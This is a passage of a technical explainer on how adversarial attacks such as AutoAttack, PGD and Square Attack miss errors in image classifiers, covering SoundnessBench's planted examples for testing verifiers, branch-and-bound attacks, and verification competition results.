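The gap was even wider when the classifier was adversarially trained with a small limit of 2/255. An ensemble of three such networks with front ends was 94.4% accurate without an attack and 90.8% accurate under AutoAttack's attacks. Boytsov and colleagues then ran APGD on the classifiers without their front ends and tried the resulting images on the full ensemble. Accuracy fell to 18.2%, so the standard attacks had missed adversarial examples for more than 70% of the test images.

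Several observations point to gradient masking. Square Attack and BPDA succeeded on single networks, and the accuracy of networks with front ends stayed above zero under gradient attacks even at an epsilon of 1. An epsilon of 1 lets an attack replace the image with any other, so a competent attack should always succeed.

Boytsov and colleagues did not establish why these gradients are useless. The front end consists entirely of differentiable operations, and it has a direct connection from input to output, which normally helps gradients pass through. The gradients had not vanished and contained no infinite or undefined values, although their extreme values were 10 to 100 times larger than in an ordinary network. These findings would fit small, steep ripples like those in the example above, since a front end can leave an image almost unchanged and still have very different slopes from one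 that does nothing.

They did check whether random ensembles defeat AutoAttack in general, using ensembles of three different network types with adversarial training and no front ends. Ordinary PGD left these ensembles about 65% accurate, although it had reduced the individual networks to between 30% and 52% on average. AutoAttack reduced the ensembles to between 29% and 47%, slightly below the individual networks' average under PGD, so it worked well despite the randomness when the gradients were informative. When AutoAttack detects a random network, it prints a warning and recommends its version for such networks. That version contains only APGD, so an evaluator who follows the advice drops Square Attack and relies entirely on gradients.

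## Can a network be trained so that its adversarial examples stay hidden?

A network can be trained this way, at least if it is small. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Testing Neural Network Verifiers*, planted 260 adversarial examples in 26 networks, ten in each. In 206 cases, neither AutoAttack nor five million steps of PGD found the planted example or any other error in the same ball. The networks are built from ordinary layers, and the attacker can read their weights and compute exact gradients. They have no randomness and no front end that an attacker could bypass, unlike the defences of Boytsov and colleagues, which depended on both.

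### Why anyone would hide an adversarial example

Zhou and colleagues wanted to test verifiers, not attacks. A verifier is sound if it reports a proof only when the ball contains no adversarial example. The mathematics may guarantee soundness, but the program can still have bugs.

Competitions between verifiers usually check soundness by comparing results. If one verifier reports a proof and another finds an adversarial example, the proof was wrong. This check can't catch a wrong proof when nobody finds an adversarial example. In a 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every question about a set of vision transformers, and no other participant could refute any of them. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver that Marabou used.

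Zhou and colleagues built SoundnessBench, a benchmark of questions with known answers. Each question is whether a network correctly classifies every point in a given ball. If the ball contains a planted adversarial example, any claimed proof of correctness is false, and nobody needs a second verifier to show it.

The planted examples have to be hard to find because most verifiers begin with a quick attack. If that attack succeeds, the verifier correctly reports an adversarial example and never runs the code that constructs proofs, so a bug in that code goes unnoticed.

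For each network, the benchmark also has ten inputs with no planted example. Without them, a program that never claims a proof could get a perfect score.

### Where the planted points lie

Each network learns only 20 inputs, which consist of random numbers and have randomly assigned labels. Four of the networks take a list of ten numbers. The others take 5 by 5 pixel images with one or three colour channels, which makes 25 or 75 numbers. The perturbation ball uses the l-infinity norm, with epsilon at 0.2 or 0.5.

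For ten of the 20 inputs, Zhou and colleagues picked a random point in the ball and a wrong class for the network to assign to it. They chose the point by moving every number in the input up or down by 98% to 100% of epsilon. With epsilon at 0.5, a value of 0.30 moves to between 0.79 and 0.80 or between −0.20 and −0.19.

The planted point therefore lies just inside one of the ball's corners, almost as far from the original input as the limit allows. Zhou and colleagues chose this distance because the network has to give the two points different labels. A ball around an input of 25 numbers has 2^25, or about 34 million, corners.

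### Training towards one error and away from all others

The training loss is the sum of two competing terms. The planting loss trains the network to misclassify the planted points, while the robustness loss uses adversarial training on all 20 inputs to train it to classify everything else in the balls correctly.

The planting loss for one point is

max(0, correct logit − target logit + 0.01),

where the target is the chosen wrong class. It falls to zero once the target logit exceeds the correct logit by 0.01, and from then on it exerts no further push. The planted point is then misclassified, but only just.

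Training with cross-entropy, the usual loss, would keep increasing the target class's lead beyond 0.01. With two classes and a lead of 0.01, the target class has a probability of 50.25% and the cross-entropy is still 0.69. Reducing it to 0.01 takes a lead of about 4.6. Zhou and colleagues found that such a large lead makes the planted example more obvious to attacks. A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose the margin is −0.01 at the planted point and rises to zero over a distance of 0.0005. If the margin were −4.6 and rose at the same rate, the error would extend 460 times as far, to 0.23, or almost half the radius when epsilon is 0.5. To keep the error within a small region, the margin would have to rise far more steeply around the planted point.

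Training on the robustness loss can also be unstable. In each epoch, or pass through the data, PGD uses up to 150 restarts of 150 steps to search every ball for the perturbation that the network handles worst. Ordinary adversarial training then adjusts the network to that one perturbation and discards it. Zhou and colleagues found that this adjustment often made the network fail on perturbations from earlier epochs, so the training did not converge.

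They therefore kept each input's perturbations from the last 300 epochs and trained on all of them together, so a correction at one point that undid the others would raise the loss. With 20 inputs, the network trained on up to 6,000 perturbed inputs in every epoch. Training lasted 5,000 epochs.

Zhou and colleagues tested both techniques on a network with one convolutional layer. The table gives the average number of planted examples, out of ten, that stayed hidden in five training runs:

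| Epsilon | Numbers per input | Both techniques | Cross-entropy as planting loss | Window of 100 | Window of 10 or 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 25 | 6.2 | 1.2 | 4.0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 75 | 10.0 | 1.2 | 8.0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 7.4 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 5.8 | 0 | 6.6 | 0 |

With a window of 1, which is ordinary adversarial training with a planting loss added, no examples stayed hidden. The attacks may have found other errors rather than the planted points. An example counts as hidden only if the attacks find no error anywhere in its ball, and a network that keeps failing on old perturbations will have other errors. A larger window may therefore help mostly by removing those other errors.

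The results also vary between training runs. In these four settings, 36 of 40 planted examples stayed hidden in the benchmark's networks, compared with 29.4 in an average run. Retraining every network once would therefore probably leave somewhat fewer than 206 of the 260 examples hidden.

### The test and its results

A planted example passed Zhou and colleagues' check if the network classified the original input correctly, the network assigned the planted point to the target class, and the attacks found no adversarial example in the ball. All 260 planted points received the target class, and the networks classified all but two of the original inputs correctly.

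The attacks were AutoAttack and PGD with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each. PGD used five million gradient steps per input, about 2,600 times as many backward passes as AutoAttack makes per image on a ten-class task.

AutoAttack cannot have run in its standard form, because the networks have only two classes and both versions of its DLR loss need more. Users who ran the standard code on two-class problems got an indexing error. Zhou and colleagues do not state which components they ran or how they adapted them. The test can have included at most APGD with cross-entropy, FAB with the only wrong class as its target, and Square Attack. Square Attack's role is least clear for the four networks whose input is a list of ten numbers, because a square patch has no obvious meaning there.

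The missing loss probably made little difference. With two classes, cross-entropy equals ln(1 + e^(−margin)), so it rises exactly when the margin falls, which is not always true with ten classes. APGD with cross-entropy would therefore have moved in the same directions as an attack on the margin itself, unless the logits were large enough for the gradient to round to zero.

The number of examples that stayed hidden differed widely between networks:

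| Network | Epsilon 0.2 | Epsilon 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, one layer | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Convolutional, two layers | 14 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Convolutional, three layers | 17 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Convolutional, with average pooling | 1 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Fully connected, smaller | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Fully connected, larger | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Convolutional, tanh activation | 18 of 20 | not tested |
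| Convolutional, sigmoid activation | 11 of 20 | not tested |
| Vision transformer | 20 of 20 | not tested |

Among the network types tested with both limits, 94 of 100 examples stayed hidden with epsilon at 0.5 and 63 of 100 with epsilon at 0.2. With the smaller limit, the planted point is closer to the original, so the network's output has to change over a shorter distance. Average pooling makes this harder because averaging neighbouring values removes some of the differences between the two points. This may be why only one example stayed hidden in the pooling networks with epsilon at 0.2. The sigmoid results were more erratic, with all ten examples hidden in one network and one in the other.

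For ten of the 26 networks, the attacks found no adversarial examples in any of the 20 balls. An evaluator would have reported 100% accuracy under attack for these networks, although their true robust accuracy was at most 50%. Across all the networks, the attacks failed on 466 of 520 inputs (89.6%), of which at most 260 can be robust. The public *SoundnessBench* dataset on Hugging Face also has 466 entries.

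On the two-layer convolutional networks with epsilon at 0.5, no verifier proved robustness within the 100-second limit for any of the ten inputs without a planted example. Accuracy under attack was 100% and certified accuracy was 0%, so the true robust accuracy could have been anywhere in between, and someone who did not know about the planting could not have told the two groups of inputs apart. Verifiers did better with epsilon at 0.2. On the one-layer network with 25 numbers per input, most of them proved that there were no errors around any of the ten inputs without a planted example. The network did have errors near the other ten inputs, but the attacks found an error near only one of them.

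### False proofs

SoundnessBench exposed bugs in three established verifiers. Two of them, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, reported false proofs of robustness for networks with average pooling. One of these networks had nine hidden adversarial examples, so robustness could not be validly proved in those nine cases. α,β-CROWN reported proofs for all nine with one search strategy and for six with another. NeuralSAT reported nine and three. Both verifiers compute their bounds with the auto_LiRPA library, which is the likely source of the error.

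The 2023 version of Marabou reported false proofs of robustness for all ten hidden examples in one tanh network and for 19 of the 20 in the vision transformers. It had also reported false proofs on vision transformers in the competition. The 2024 version reported no false proofs on the tanh networks and does not support vision transformers. A fourth verifier, PyRAT, reported no false proofs on the networks it supports.

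For a pooling network with a single hidden example, Zhou and colleagues list NeuralSAT as having both proved robustness and found an adversarial example. The same run cannot produce both results, so this entry needs correcting. NeuralSAT's false claims on the network with nine hidden examples are enough to make the case against it without this entry.

The benchmark detects a bug only if it leads to a complete false proof. To measure how large a bug has to be to be detected, Zhou and colleagues added artificial bugs to α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. One bug made the verifier examine a smaller ball and assume narrower ranges for the values inside the network. Shrinking the ball by just over 2% excludes every planted point, because each coordinate of a planted point has moved by at least 98% of epsilon. But the first false proof appeared only at a reduction of between 26% and 50%, depending on the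 network and the verifier. With smaller reductions, the verifiers presumably could not complete a proof even for the shrunken ball.

The other artificial bug affected how these verifiers split a hard question into smaller ones. It discarded a random share of the smaller questions without examining them, and the first false proof appeared when that share reached 38% to 45%.

*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) instead tests verifiers on networks that are robust by construction. It found another bug in popular verifiers and several problems with how they handle numerical tolerances.

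### Why five million steps find nothing

The errors around the planted points are probably very small. The planting loss has no further effect once the wrong class leads by 0.01, and adversarial training corrects any error that PGD finds nearby.

To get a sense of the scale, take a ball of radius 0.5 around an input of 25 numbers, and suppose that the error fills a cube that extends 0.0005 from the planted point in each direction. The cube's share of the ball is then

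(0.0005 / 0.5)^25 = 10^−75.

By the 3/*n* rule, random sampling would need about 3 × 10^75 points to find the cube. The cube's size is an assumption, and the true error region may be larger, especially if the boundary is much further away in some directions than in the nearest one.

A gradient attack can find a planted example even if it occupies only a tiny share of the ball, as long as enough starting points lead downhill to it. The training works against such paths. Whenever PGD follows a slope to an error, that error enters the window, and the network trains on it for the next 300 epochs. PGD makes up to 750,000 runs in each ball over the whole training. A planted example can therefore remain in the network and pass the test only if very few of these runs lead to it, or if the training has removed the slopes that led to it.

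The final test is consistent with this account, because 1,000 runs could plausibly all fail even if each had up to about a 0.3% chance of success.

The planted point is even harder to find because it lies just inside a corner. In the l-infinity norm, gradient attacks often end at a corner. With epsilon at 0.5, each of the planted point's 25 coordinates is between 0 and 0.01 inside its limit, and the one furthest inside is typically 0.0096 from its limit, which is 19 times as far as the cube in the example extends. The network can therefore classify even the nearest corner correctly. Adversarial training probably makes this more likely, because the perturbations in its window come from an attack that often ends at corners.

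From the corner, the attack would have to move each coordinate inwards by a different small amount. After seven halvings, APGD's step is still 0.0078, about 16 times the distance the cube extends from the planted point. Such steps can easily jump over the error, even when the slopes point towards it.

Square Attack tests only the corners of the ball, so it can succeed only if the error region reaches one. A computer could try all 34 million corners of a 25-dimensional ball, or all 1,024 for the networks with ten inputs. Even this exhaustive search would miss an error region that lies inside the ball without reaching a corner.

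Square Attack is also at a disadvantage on such small images. In the TorchAttacks version, squares never cover the bottom row or the rightmost column. On a 5-by-5 image, this leaves 9 of the 25 pixels with the signs of the initial stripes. With one colour channel, the stripes match a randomly chosen corner on all 9 pixels in one run out of 512. In the other runs, the attack cannot reach the corner nearest to the planted point, however many queries it makes.

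FAB has a different difficulty because it estimates the distance to the boundary from the slopes at the current point. Adversarial training has made those slopes low or misleading around the original input. A boundary that encloses a tiny region near one corner barely affects them, so they don't direct FAB towards it.

### From random numbers to photographs

SoundnessBench contains 206 hidden adversarial examples, and one is enough to refute the claim that any network which passes these tests has no adversarial examples. This is true even if the networks in the benchmark are unrealistic. To infer robustness from a passed test, an evaluator needs further reason to think that the network being tested is unlike those in SoundnessBench.

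Each network in the benchmark has to be right only in the regions around 20 inputs, which it can memorise, and Zhou and colleagues note that overfitting does not matter for their purpose. An ordinary image classifier for CIFAR-10 trains on 50,000 photographs, and evaluators measure its robustness on test images left out of training. A developer who wanted to hide errors near those test images would have to know the images in advance or find a method that generalises to new ones.

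The training would also take a lot of computation at that scale. Using 300 perturbations for each of 50,000 photographs produces 15 million images, and searching around each photograph with 150 restarts of 150 steps takes more than a billion gradient computations per epoch. But a developer who only wanted to hide errors near a few chosen images would not need to do this for every photograph.

The effect of more dimensions is harder to predict, because the benchmark tested only two input sizes, 25 and 75 numbers, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072. Excluding the erratic sigmoid networks, 82 of 100 planted examples stayed hidden at each size. A larger space has more places to hide an error, but each gradient also gives the attack more directions in which to lower the margin.

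These errors may matter less in practice because the margins are tiny. An image file with 256 levels per colour can only store values in steps of 1/255, or about 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about eight times as far as the cube in the earlier example extends from the planted point. If errors in a photograph classifier were as narrow as that cube, saving the image could remove them, and an attacker who had to submit a file might be unable to use them. They would still count as adversarial examples under the usual definition, which allows any value between 0 and 1, so a verifier would be correct not to certify the classifier as robust.

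Ordinary training has no planting loss, and in the ablation even a planting loss produced no hidden examples without a long window. Errors this well hidden may therefore be rare in networks that nobody designed to contain them. Adversarial training could still leave some by accident, because it corrects only the errors that its own attack finds, and similar attacks would tend to miss the ones that remain. SoundnessBench cannot show how common such errors are near natural images, because Zhou and colleagues decided in advance how many to plant.

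## Which methods find the examples that these attacks miss?

APGD, FAB and Square Attack move an image step by step within the perturbation ball, so they depend on how the margin changes along the way. Other methods search over the states of the network's internal units. They don't need the margin to fall on the way to an adversarial example, and they have found examples that AutoAttack and hundreds of thousands of PGD steps missed. But they can take minutes or hours per image and work mainly on small networks.

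### Units that are on or off

Many image classifiers consist mainly of ReLU units. A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, *z*. If *z* is positive, the unit is on and outputs *z*. Otherwise, it is off and outputs 0. As long as a unit stays on or stays off, its output is a linear function of its inputs. The whole network is therefore linear across any part of the ball in which no unit switches.

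An activation pattern lists the state of every unit. Each pattern has its own region of the ball, which may be empty, and the margin is linear inside that region. Finding the lowest margin there means solving a linear program for each wrong class, a type of problem that standard software solves exactly and efficiently. The lowest margin in the whole ball is the lowest one over all patterns, but checking them all is difficult because *N* units have 2^*N* patterns.

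A mixed-integer program covers all the patterns at once. It adds a variable *s* for each unit, which must be 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. Suppose that *z* stays between *l* and *u* everywhere in the ball, with *l* below zero and *u* above it. The unit's output *a* then has to satisfy four constraints:

- *a* ≥ 0
- *a* ≥ *z*
- *a* ≤ *u* · *s*
- *a* ≤ *z* − *l* · (1 − *s*)

When *s* is 0, the third constraint becomes *a* ≤ 0, so *a* must be 0, and the second constraint then allows only inputs with *z* ≤ 0. When *s* is 1, the fourth constraint becomes *a* ≤ *z*, so *a* must equal *z*, and the first constraint then allows only inputs with *z* ≥ 0. A unit that can't switch anywhere in the ball needs no *s*, so tighter limits on *z* make the program smaller by showing that more units can't switch.

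### A network with two units

Suppose that the perturbation is a single number *d* between −1 and 1, and that the network has two units, with *z*₁ = *d* + 0.5 and *z*₂ = *d* − 0.5. Their outputs are *a*₁ and *a*₂, and the margin is 0.2 + *a*₁ − 4*a*₂. There are four patterns:

| Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Values of *d* | Margin | Lowest margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | −1 to −0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
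| on | off | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.7 + *d* | 0.2, at *d* = −0.5 |
| on | on | 0.5 to 1 | 2.7 − 3*d* | −0.3, at *d* = 1 |
| off | on | none | – | – |

The lowest margin in the ball is −0.3, and every *d* above 0.9 is an adversarial example. Gradient descent from *d* = 0 misses these examples because it moves left, where the margin falls to 0.2 and then stays flat, and it stops there because the gradient is zero. It does find one from any start above 0.5, and Square Attack would find one by trying *d* = 1. The linear programs find the minimum without needing a starting point.

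They also don't depend on how much of the ball is adversarial. A steep-sided version of the narrow notch described earlier takes only a few ReLU units to build. Its sides are linear pieces like any others, so a solver would find the lowest point however narrow the notch was, unless rounding errors hid it.

### Branch and bound

Solving a separate linear program for each pattern is impossible for most networks. Solvers therefore use branch and bound: they split the problem on one unit, calculate a lower bound on the margin in each branch, and discard any branch whose bound is above zero. In the example, the search could go as follows:

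1. Before any split, *a*₁ is between 0 and 1.5, and *a*₂ is between 0 and 0.5. The margin is at least 0.2 + 0 − 4 × 0.5 = −1.8, so an adversarial example is possible. The solver splits on unit 2.
2. If unit 2 is off, *a*₂ is 0 and the margin is at least 0.2. The solver discards this branch.
3. If unit 2 is on, *d* is at least 0.5, so *a*₁ is between 1 and 1.5. The margin is at least 0.2 + 1 − 2 = −0.8, so the branch stays. Unit 1 is on throughout, which leaves nothing to split.
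4. The solver minimises 2.7 − 3*d* for *d* between 0.5 and 1, and finds −0.3 at *d* = 1.

The search needed one linear program for the four patterns. Splitting on unit 1 first would have taken longer, because the branch with unit 1 on would still have had a bound of −1.8.

Better bounds also save work. The bound of −1.8 assumes that *a*₁ can be 0 while *a*₂ is 0.5, but no single *d* gives both values. A common improvement is to let *s* take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the mixed-integer program into a linear one. This raises the first bound in the example to −0.3, which happens to be the true minimum. In larger networks, such bounds are usually too low until the solver has split on many units.

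If the solver discards every branch, it has proved that the ball contains no adversarial example. Many verifiers use this kind of search, so they can also find adversarial examples.

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake gave such mixed-integer programs to general-purpose solvers in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2019). Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) write in *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks* that this approach is often a few orders of magnitude slower than ordinary attacks. It can take hours even on a small network, unless the network's training made it easy to verify. A general-purpose solver doesn't exploit the structure of a neural network and makes little use of graphics processors (GPUs). It also can't build on the inputs that faster attacks find that almost fool the network.

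Verifiers have since become much faster on networks trained to be easy to verify. Zhang and colleagues retested two such networks, which were among the largest that Tjeng and colleagues had tested. They used ordinary attacks and a newer verifier to determine whether each correctly classified test image had an adversarial example, and succeeded for all the images on one network and all but one on the other.

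### BaB-Attack

Zhang and colleagues developed BaB-Attack to search for adversarial examples on networks that are harder to verify. Verifiers usually split the branch with the worst bound first, which produces a wide, shallow tree. An adversarial example has a complete activation pattern, which lies at the bottom of the tree, so BaB-Attack is designed to reach the bottom quickly.

BaB-Attack uses a beam search, which follows only a limited number of branches at a time. Each round splits every branch into 256 smaller ones by splitting on eight more units. A GPU computes their bounds in large batches. BaB-Attack discards the branches with positive bounds and picks at random from the rest, favouring those with the lowest bounds. It then passes the most promising branches to a mixed-integer solver, which can solve them much more easily because so many units are already fixed.

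Attacks that take little compute help to narrow the search further. BaB-Attack first runs a version of PGD from varied starting points and keeps the altered images with the lowest margins, though the network still classifies them correctly. If a unit has the same state in all of these images, BaB-Attack searches only for adversarial examples in which it has that state too. This shortcut, called diving, saves time but can miss an adversarial example in which the unit has a different state.

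At the same time, a local search takes one near miss, frees the units whose states vary among the near misses, and keeps the other units fixed. The solver then looks for the lowest margin over all combinations of the free units' states, including those that a gradient attack could reach only by first raising the margin. Zhang and colleagues also ran PGD from the near misses, but it didn't help because earlier attacks had already optimised them.

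BaB-Attack drops some branches that could still contain an adversarial example, so its failure to find one doesn't prove that none exists. A version that returned to every dropped branch would eventually determine whether each image has one, but usually not in a feasible amount of time.

### Images that other attacks could not break

Zhang and colleagues tested BaB-Attack on six small networks, each with two convolutional layers. From the 10,000 test images for each network, they selected correctly classified images for which AutoAttack had found no adversarial examples. Two versions of PGD, each with 500 restarts of 1,000 steps, had also found none for these images, and the verifier α,β-CROWN could not prove that none existed.

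The table shows the number of undecided images for which each method found an adversarial example. The mixed-integer solver and BaB-Attack had up to an hour per image. The times in brackets are averages that exclude images on which the method timed out.

| Network | Epsilon | Undecided images | Mixed-integer solver | BaB-Attack | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (MNIST) | 0.3 | 47 | 20 (66 s) | 20 (36 s) | 4 |
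| B (MNIST) | 0.3 | 616 | 20 (2,210 s) | 32 (167 s) | 3 |
| C (CIFAR-10) | 2/255 | 151 | 3 (989 s) | 3 (55 s) | 0 |
| D (CIFAR-10) | 2/255 | 265 | 1 (867 s) | 1 (96 s) | 0 |
| E (CIFAR-10) | 2/255 | 914 | 3 (1,852 s) | 6 (108 s) | 0 |
| F (CIFAR-10) | 2/255 | 1,207 | 9 (938 s) | 26 (66 s) | 0 |
| Total | | 3,200 | 56 | 88 | 7 |

Square Attack had 20 restarts of 7,000 queries on these images. FAB, with 50 restarts of 100 steps, broke none of them. PGD failed in all 500 restarts, so by the 3/*n* rule its chance of success on an image is below about 0.6% per run. Yet at least 88 of the images had an adversarial example.

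The solver took 9 to 18 times as long as BaB-Attack on every network except A, where both were fast. Zhang and colleagues gave the solver much tighter limits on each unit's *z* than Tjeng and colleagues had used, so the original method would probably have done worse.

Still, BaB-Attack broke less than 3% of the undecided images. On network B, it broke 32 images, which lowered the accuracy under attack only from 73.62% to 73.30%, and left 584 undecided. Zhang and colleagues compared margins on four networks, and on the unbroken images BaB-Attack came closer to causing an error than PGD or AutoAttack did.

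Most of the successes on network B came from the local search. A beam search that picked branches at random found adversarial examples for 4 of the 616 images, and one that used the verifier's bounds found them for 6. Adding diving to the second search raised this to 10, while adding the local search instead raised it to 31. All the parts together found adversarial examples for 32 images.

BaB-Attack seems to depend heavily on fast attacks getting close to an adversarial example. This could hurt it on networks like those in SoundnessBench, where training has removed many of the slopes that lead towards the planted example. The near misses may lie in the wrong part of the ball, in which case both diving and the local search would start from misleading patterns. BaB-Attack is older than SoundnessBench, so its original tests do not cover this case.

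### Verifiers on SoundnessBench

Verifiers can find some of the planted examples, because they report any adversarial example they come across while searching. Zhou and colleagues gave several verifiers 100 seconds for each of the 206 hidden examples. Their averages imply that α,β-CROWN found ten when it split on units and seven when it split the ranges of the input values. NeuralSAT found six and ten respectively, and PyRAT found none. Attacks with far larger budgets had missed all of these examples, so the verifiers probably found most of them through branch and bound.

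No verifier found a hidden example in the vision transformers, the tanh networks or the networks with two convolutional layers. Zhou and colleagues estimated the average distance from a planted example to the nearest correctly classified point in two of the benchmark's networks. It was 0.00026 in a pooling network with epsilon at 0.5, and 0.00073 in a vision transformer with epsilon at 0.2. The number of units is a bigger obstacle for branch and bound than the narrowness of these misclassified regions. Even the network with one convolutional layer has 1,120 more units in its fully connected layers.

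SoundnessBench later became part of VNN-COMP, an annual competition between verifiers. A verifier earns 10 points for a correct answer, whether a proof or an adversarial example, and loses 150 for an incorrect one. The team behind α,β-CROWN proposed and competed in the SoundnessBench rounds in 2025 and 2026. Every question in the 2025 round had a planted adversarial example, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

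The 2026 round also included questions without an adversarial example. It had 60 questions about two networks with simple architectures, and the time limit averaged 150 seconds. At least one tool produced a valid adversarial example for 45 questions, tools proved robustness for 14 others, and one remained open (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

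| Tool | Adversarial examples found | Proofs | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 45 | 14 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 39 | 14 | 0 |
| n2v | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 13 | 14 | 8 |
| PyRAT | 7 | 14 | 0 |
| CORA | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 0 | 11 | 0 |

The organisers checked each adversarial example by running the network on it. Five of the 45 came from α,β-CROWN alone. Because of its penalty, however, α,β-CROWN finished the round behind Vibecheck, another verifier.

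The results list how long each tool took, but not whether an attack or branch and bound found the adversarial example. One clue is that SuperSimple, which runs PGD and then tries to prove robustness without any branching, found none of the 45. Its PGD code does work on other networks, because SuperSimple found 33 adversarial examples on two CIFAR-100 networks, as many as any other tool.

α,β-CROWN typically needed less than a second to complete a proof but between 20 and 113 seconds to find an adversarial example. It evidently kept searching long after a quick proof had failed, so the examples could have come from branch and bound or from a long attack.

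n2v more likely found its examples with its PGD attack than with its exact analysis, since it didn't prove robustness for any of the 14 robust cases. If so, at least some of the 2026 examples were easier for gradient attacks to find than the original 206.

The 2026 results therefore don't show how much verifiers have improved since the original tests. The α,β-CROWN team also knew how the planting worked and could have adapted its search to it. Under the 2025 rules, participants had to choose their settings before the organisers released the final questions, but a team could still adapt to a general method of planting. Vibecheck, from a different team, found 39 of the 45, so outsiders could find most of the examples too.

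### The cost of a complete search

In the worst case, branch and bound has to examine every activation pattern. Network A, the smaller of the two MNIST networks in the BaB-Attack tests, has 520 units in its last two hidden layers alone, which gives more than 10^156 patterns. Good bounds can eliminate almost all of them, but no known method does so quickly for every network.

There is a theoretical reason to doubt that such a method exists. The problem is NP-hard, so an efficient solution would also give efficient solutions to a large class of difficult problems. One of these is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "*x*₁ or *x*₂ or not *x*₃".

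VNN-COMP includes a set of questions by Edoardo Manino that turn 3-SAT formulas into ReLU networks with one hidden layer. For a formula with *v* variables and *c* clauses, the network has *c* + 2*v* hidden units. One construction with this number of units uses one for each clause. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the unit for the clause above computes

max(0, 1 − *x*₁ − *x*₂ − (1 − *x*₃)),

which is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true.

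The inputs can take any value between 0 and 1, so the network also needs a check that each one is exactly 0 or 1. For each variable, two units compute *x* and max(0, 2*x* − 1). Their difference is zero only when *x* is 0 or 1. The formula has a solution if and only if some input makes all of these differences and clause units zero. A program that could quickly find such an input in any network, or prove that there is none, could therefore solve every 3-SAT formula quickly.

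NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and many individual problems are much easier. In 2026, four tools, including α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, answered all 100 of Manino's questions, which used formulas of up to 100 variables. But under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can plant errors in a network so that no efficient search can find them.

Network size is often the more immediate limit. Zhang and colleagues intended BaB-Attack for networks whose robustness must be established precisely, not for large vision models that even the best verifiers can't handle. They recommend it only for images on which faster attacks have failed, because it easily takes minutes per image, while gradient attacks often take seconds. With the one-hour limit per image, 10,000 such images could take up to 14 months on a single machine.

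The number of parameters alone doesn't determine whether a verifier will succeed. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of an ImageNet network with 138 million parameters. But the perturbations in these properties ranged from a single pixel to the whole image, and a smaller perturbation leaves fewer units that can switch.

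## How much do the attacks miss on ordinary image classifiers?

For most image classifiers, nobody knows how many adversarial examples AutoAttack misses, because verifiers can't determine whether one exists for enough of the images. The exceptions are networks trained to be easy to verify. On several of these, proofs show that AutoAttack overestimates robust accuracy by less than one percentage point. On networks with ordinary adversarial training, newer attacks typically lower AutoAttack's estimate by about 0.1 points, so the overestimate is at least that large.

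### Networks with proofs

On the MNIST network for which Croce and Hein had a proved lower bound on robust accuracy, AutoAttack missed adversarial examples for at most 0.64% of the test images. This figure is so low only because of Square Attack, which by itself reduced accuracy to 93.97%, compared with 93.96% for the whole ensemble. The best gradient attack, targeted APGD, reduced accuracy only to 94.88%, so it missed adversarial examples for at least 92 of the 10,000 images.

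*CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark of certified training, lists accuracy under attack next to certified accuracy for more networks. Certified training aims to produce networks that a verifier can prove robust. One common method, interval bound propagation (IBP), computes a range for every unit's output over the whole ball and trains the network to classify correctly even in the worst case these ranges allow.

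The table combines these results with those for Croce and Hein's network and a CIFAR-10 network listed on RobustBench. The last column shows the largest possible share of test images on which the attack missed an adversarial example.

| Network | Epsilon | Under attack | Certified | Largest possible miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, built for verification | 0.3 | 93.96% | 93.32% | 0.64 points |
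| CIFAR-10, built for verification | 8/255 | 32.64% | 32.24% | 0.40 points |
| MNIST, IBP | 0.1 | 98.27% | 98.26% | 0.01 points |
| MNIST, IBP | 0.3 | 94.30% | 93.80% | 0.50 points |
| CIFAR-10, IBP | 2/255 | 56.10% | 55.99% | 0.11 points |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 0.1 | 98.97% | about 0% | about 99 points |

For the MNIST network with IBP and an epsilon of 0.1, only one of the 10,000 test images remained undecided. For the adversarially trained network in the last row, the verifier could not prove robustness for any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds per image. That network may well be as robust as the attack suggests, but the verification results provide almost no evidence either way.

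### Certified CIFAR-10 networks from 2026

The 2026 verification competition included newer certified networks with much higher accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report the verifier α,β-CROWN's results on all 10,000 test images for each of six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. A network may or may not be robust on images where the verifier timed out, so its robust accuracy lies between its certified accuracy and that figure plus the share of images that timed out.

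| Network | Epsilon | No attack | Certified | Timeouts | Range for robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CNN-7 | 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04–72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, wide CNN-7 | 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28–74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-7 | 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.49–36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, wide CNN-7 | 8/255 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.60–35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, CNN-7 | 1/255 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 27.81–30.17% |
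| TinyImageNet, wide CNN-7 | 1/255 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 28.35–32.36% |

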